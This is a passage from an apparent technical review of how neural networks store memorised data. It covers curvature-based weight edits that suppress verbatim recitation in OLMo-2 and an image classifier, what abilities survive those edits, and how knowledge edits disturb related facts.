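They first tried this on an image classifier trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label to 81.6% of the mislabelled training pictures. Afterwards that fell to 3.5%, and the share given the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network therefore had general features that could identify many of the mislabelled pictures correctly, but the memorised exceptions had been overriding them. This is much more direct evidence that one set of weights can hold both than Zhang and colleagues got from training on partly corrupted labels.

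For language, they edited three late layers of the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, whose training data is public. The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, compared with 99.9% before the edit. On a separate set of memorised historical quotations, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off, did nearly as well on passages like those in its list, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations.

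Curvature may not be essential to this result. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting the components that contribute least to the size of a matrix, without using activations or gradients. This worked about as well on the 7-billion-weight model, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The curvature edit did better on the quotations in a smaller model and recovered more true labels in the image classifier. Merullo and colleagues also used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit, so the method still needs some examples.

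### What survived the edit

After the curvature edit, the larger language model's abilities declined by very different amounts.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

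The loss of accuracy on facts seemed to depend on how common they were. Accuracy on rarer relations, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78%, while accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations using results from an earlier model with different training data, so the ordering is approximate. The difference suggests that a model's stored knowledge of common facts depends more on components that many examples share than its knowledge of rare facts does.

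In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the original model had memorised such sums or calculated them using directions that few other tasks need. A direction can have low average curvature because it stores one example, or because it supports a general skill that the sampled text rarely requires. The edit therefore shows that recitation and logical reasoning are partly separable in the weights, but not that everything it removes is memorised training data.

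The separation was also far from complete, as both kinds of text activated both sets of directions. In one layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions about 23% more strongly than other text did, and other text activated the sharpest tenth about 26% more strongly than memorised text did. The edit also made the model worse at predicting text in general, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 19.0 to 22.8.

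Curvature is less informative about individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how the loss curves as the input changes, rather than as the weights change. The difference between curvature on training pictures and on new ones showed when a diffusion model had started to memorise, but the curvature at a single picture did not show how many copies of it the training data contained. For individual pictures, the paper instead uses a leave-out definition of memorisation.

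### Does memorised text have a place of its own?

Attempts to locate memorised content have produced mixed results. Álvarez Lucendo describes work by Stoehr and colleagues on a small GPT-Neo model, in which recall often depended on a few distinctive tokens that one attention head mostly processed. That head may detect those tokens without storing the rest of the passage. Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by editing a few layers, but still think memorisation is probably highly distributed.

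Feldman and Zhang tested whether image classifiers memorise mainly in their last layer. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on thousands of random subsets. 38 training pictures then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Leaving a picture out of the last layer's training made little difference because the earlier layers had already learned to place it near others with the same label.

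Language models may instead have no special weights for memorised passages and reconstruct them using features learned from language in general. This would explain why memorised text is hard to locate and why removing it often damages the rest of the model. Merullo and colleagues found that logical reasoning survived an edit that stopped most recitation, which is evidence against the strongest version of this idea. But shared features could still play a large role. If reciting a passage requires both general knowledge of grammar and a few narrow components, deleting the narrow components is enough to stop it.

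A model that stops reciting a passage has not necessarily lost the information in it. Memorised sequences can seem forgotten at one point in training and reappear later without the model seeing them again. An edited model may similarly retain part of a passage that it no longer recites when given the usual opening.

### When editing one fact disturbs others

Knowledge editing has the narrower aim of changing a single fact and leaving everything else as it was. Its side effects can reveal how a model stores facts. In a lookup table with codes at right angles, an editor can change one entry without affecting any other. If the codes overlap, the change also affects other entries through crosstalk, but with random codes the affected facts needn't be related to the edited one.

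When a model shares codes between facts, however, editing one fact can change others. In the earlier example, Alice, Raul, Paris and Java could all have a code of 1, which led the model to infer that Raul programs in Java. An editor could remove Alice's connection with Java by setting Java's code to 0, but this would also remove Raul's. Setting Alice's code to 0 instead would also remove her connection with Paris. With longer codes, an editor can sometimes avoid these side effects, but only by moving the codes in directions that the other facts don't use.

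*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studies this problem in transformers trained on artificial knowledge graphs, whose facts follow from how the entities are arranged. Editing one fact also distorted the codes for other entities and made the model worse at recalling and inferring facts about them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expected a similar problem with geometric memories.

Damage to related facts is therefore evidence that they share codes, but it doesn't show that the model had stored every relation between them in advance. Wang and colleagues studied two-hop networks, which look up two facts one after the other. In these networks, changing the stored identity of Russ's spouse would also change the answer about where his spouse was born. To tell these cases apart, researchers can check whether the edit also alters the codes of entities that are involved in neither the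 edited fact nor any lookup that uses it.
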